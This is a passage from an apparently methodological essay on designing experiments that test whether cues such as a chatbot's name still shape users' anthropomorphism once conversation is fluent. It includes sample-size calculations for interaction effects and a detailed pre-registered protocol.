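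Some researchers hope to change the text more precisely by altering the model's internal activity, as Kirk and colleagues did, instead of its instructions. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) proposes a method for this and a score for how much a change also affects features that should stay the same. The score is probably more valuable than the method, because steering a model towards warmth could lengthen its replies, just as a prompt can.

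### Crossing the cue with the model

The first three designs cannot show whether fluent conversation has made a cue redundant, because each tests the cue at roughly one level of conversational quality. In the fourth design, the researcher tests the same cue on a clumsy chatbot and a fluent one in the same month, and can then directly calculate how much the cue's effect differs between them (the interaction contrast).

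Pataranutaporn and colleagues did this with ELIZA and GPT-3, and needed only about 50 people per group because the difference in trust was so large. In 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann ran a much larger version, crossing their more sycophantic prompt with two models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Their 1,510 participants produced about 2,500 conversations for each of the four combinations. However, both models are fluent, and sycophancy differs from cues such as a name or portrait.

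A newer model may also know more, answer faster and write longer replies, so comparing two models shows the effect of swapping models and not of fluency alone. *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making* (2026) avoids this confound by planting mistakes in the conversation. In one version, the chatbot repeated a question the user had already answered, gave a reply that didn't fit, and made a recommendation that partly ignored the user's attitude to risk. The same method would work on an LLM, but a chatbot that makes three mistakes still converses far better than ELIZA. The experiment also changed the chatbot's picture, name and style together, so it can't isolate the effect of the name either.

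The design is rare partly because someone has to build or maintain a bad chatbot, which few companies have reason to do. The larger obstacle is that it needs many participants. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, gathered studies that compared artificial and human partners whose behaviour matched. The 146 studies in their meta-analysis had a mean of 163 participants and a median of about 116. An experiment that divided 163 people among four groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the cue's effect only if the change were at least about 0.88 standard deviations, which is larger than the whole effect of most cues.

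### How many people it takes

Suppose a name raises ratings by 0.2 standard deviations, whichever chatbot uses it. The experiment has *N* people, a quarter of them in each group, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1. To estimate the name's average effect, the researcher compares the half who saw the name with the half who didn't. The standard error of that difference is

√(1/(*N*/2) + 1/(*N*/2)) = 2/√*N*

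For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. The result has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level, and a further 0.84 allows for bad luck in the sample. So

2.8 × 2/√*N* = 0.2, which gives √*N* = 28 and *N* = 784

Now suppose the name's effect is 0.2 with the clumsy chatbot but only 0.1 with the fluent one. The contrast to detect is 0.1. It combines four averages, each based on only *N*/4 people, so each has a variance of 4/*N*. Variances add up whether the averages are added or subtracted, so the contrast has a variance of 16/*N* and a standard error of 4/√*N*. This time

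2.8 × 4/√*N* = 0.1, which gives √*N* = 112 and *N* = 12,544

The standard error is twice as large and the effect is half as large, so √*N* must be four times as large and *N* 16 times as large. An experiment with 784 people would detect the halving only about 11% of the time.

Other changes are easier to detect, as the table shows.

| Effect with the clumsy chatbot | Effect with the fluent chatbot | Size of the change | People needed |
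|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12,544 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 3,136 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 784 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | about 1,130 |

The starting effect in the last row is roughly Emma's lead over ChatBotX in mindful anthropomorphism. Researchers who want to know whether fluency weakens cues in general would do well to start with a strong cue or a package of cues and test single cues later.

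Researchers can also use fewer participants by having each person talk to both chatbots. Suppose half the people see names on both chatbots and half see names on neither. The researcher subtracts each person's rating of the clumsy chatbot from their rating of the fluent one, then compares the two halves. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the differences is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as for a single rating. The standard error falls from 4/√*N* to 2/√*N*, and detecting the halving takes 3,136 people instead of 12,544. With a correlation of 0.3, it would take about 4,400.

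Having everyone try all four combinations would save even more, but people would see a name appear and disappear and could guess what the experiment was about.

### A protocol for testing a name

A name makes a good worked example because it is easy to change and companies use names widely. Reani and colleagues also recently found a near-zero effect for the name "David", which can serve as a benchmark.

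The experiment uses the design just described, with 3,500 people. Each person does two short tasks, such as changing a delivery and choosing a gift, one with a current LLM and one with a rule-based chatbot, in random order. Half the participants see human names and half see "Assistant", a more neutral comparison than "bot#156", which emphasizes that the chatbot is a machine. The human names come at random from a list of 20, so that the result doesn't depend on people's associations with a particular name. Everyone learns at the start that both chatbots are AI. A pilot should confirm that the rule-based chatbot can finish the tasks and that its ratings aren't clustered at the bottom of the scale, as ELIZA's were.

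The chatbot's name should appear on the screen but not in the system prompt. *Compared to What?* (2026) warns that a one-word edit to a prompt can change how a model interprets it in more ways than the researcher intended. For example, a model told that it is Emma may write more warmly. The prompt can instead contain a placeholder, which the software replaces with "Emma" or "Assistant" on the user's screen. When a user types "Thanks, Emma", the software changes the name back to the placeholder before passing the message to the model. Companies do put names in prompts, so a researcher who wants to predict the effect on a real product could add a group in which the model receives the name.

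The researchers record the model's exact version, settings and dates of use, and run all groups at the same time so that an unannounced update would affect every group equally. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models to see whether their own model was typical. Sending a set like this to the experiment's model every day would show whether its behaviour had changed. Half the LLM conversations could use a second company's model, preferably one with downloadable weights that other researchers can still run in five years. Shared software such as the tool in *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) would make the interface easier to reproduce.

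To check the transcripts, the researchers have another LLM rate the replies for warmth and accuracy with all names hidden, and people check a random sample of its ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann checked their automatic ratings this way. Software counts the words and turns. When the opening messages are identical, the first replies from the named and unnamed versions should differ only by chance. If they differ by more than that, the name has probably leaked into the prompt. Later differences may be part of the name's effect, so the researchers should report them without adjusting the main result for them.

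A second stage can estimate how much of the effect comes through the conversation. New participants read transcripts from the first stage with the names swapped at random, so some read a conversation with "Emma" that originally took place with "Assistant". Researchers can then estimate the name's effect on readers by comparing responses to the same transcripts under each name, and its effect on the conversation by comparing responses to transcripts from the two original groups under the same name. Readers may respond less strongly than the original participants, so the two estimates may not add up to the first stage's effect.

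The main outcome is mindful anthropomorphism, measured on a seven-point scale to allow comparison with Araujo's experiment. Separate questions ask how well the chatbot communicated and whether it has feelings or intentions. To measure behaviour, the researchers ask participants to choose one of the two chatbots for a final conversation, and they honour the choice. They wait until the end to ask what the chatbots were called. People who can't remember stay in the analysis, because someone may forget a name that influenced them, and dropping those people could make the groups unequal.

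Other exclusions need similar care. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues removed 260 people from their second study for unsuitable written answers given after the chat. If participants write duller answers after talking to a dull chatbot, such a rule removes more people from one group than from another. Researchers should place attention checks before random assignment and report how many people dropped out of each group.

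An equivalence bound of a quarter of Emma's lead, or 0.29 points, is too generous here because that lead came from a name and informal language together. A stricter bound is 0.1 standard deviations, or about 0.16 points given the spread in Reani and colleagues' ratings. With 3,500 people and a correlation of 0.5, the experiment would have about an 81% chance of showing that the name's effect on the LLM is within the stricter bound if the true effect is zero. The same holds for the contrast.

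The researchers register the plan publicly before the first participant arrives. Afterwards they publish the prompts, the software and, with consent, the transcripts without personal details. They report all four averages and standard deviations, the name's effect on each chatbot, and the difference between those two effects, with intervals for each. They also analyze each participant's first conversation separately, because meeting a clumsy chatbot first could make the LLM seem more human than it otherwise would.
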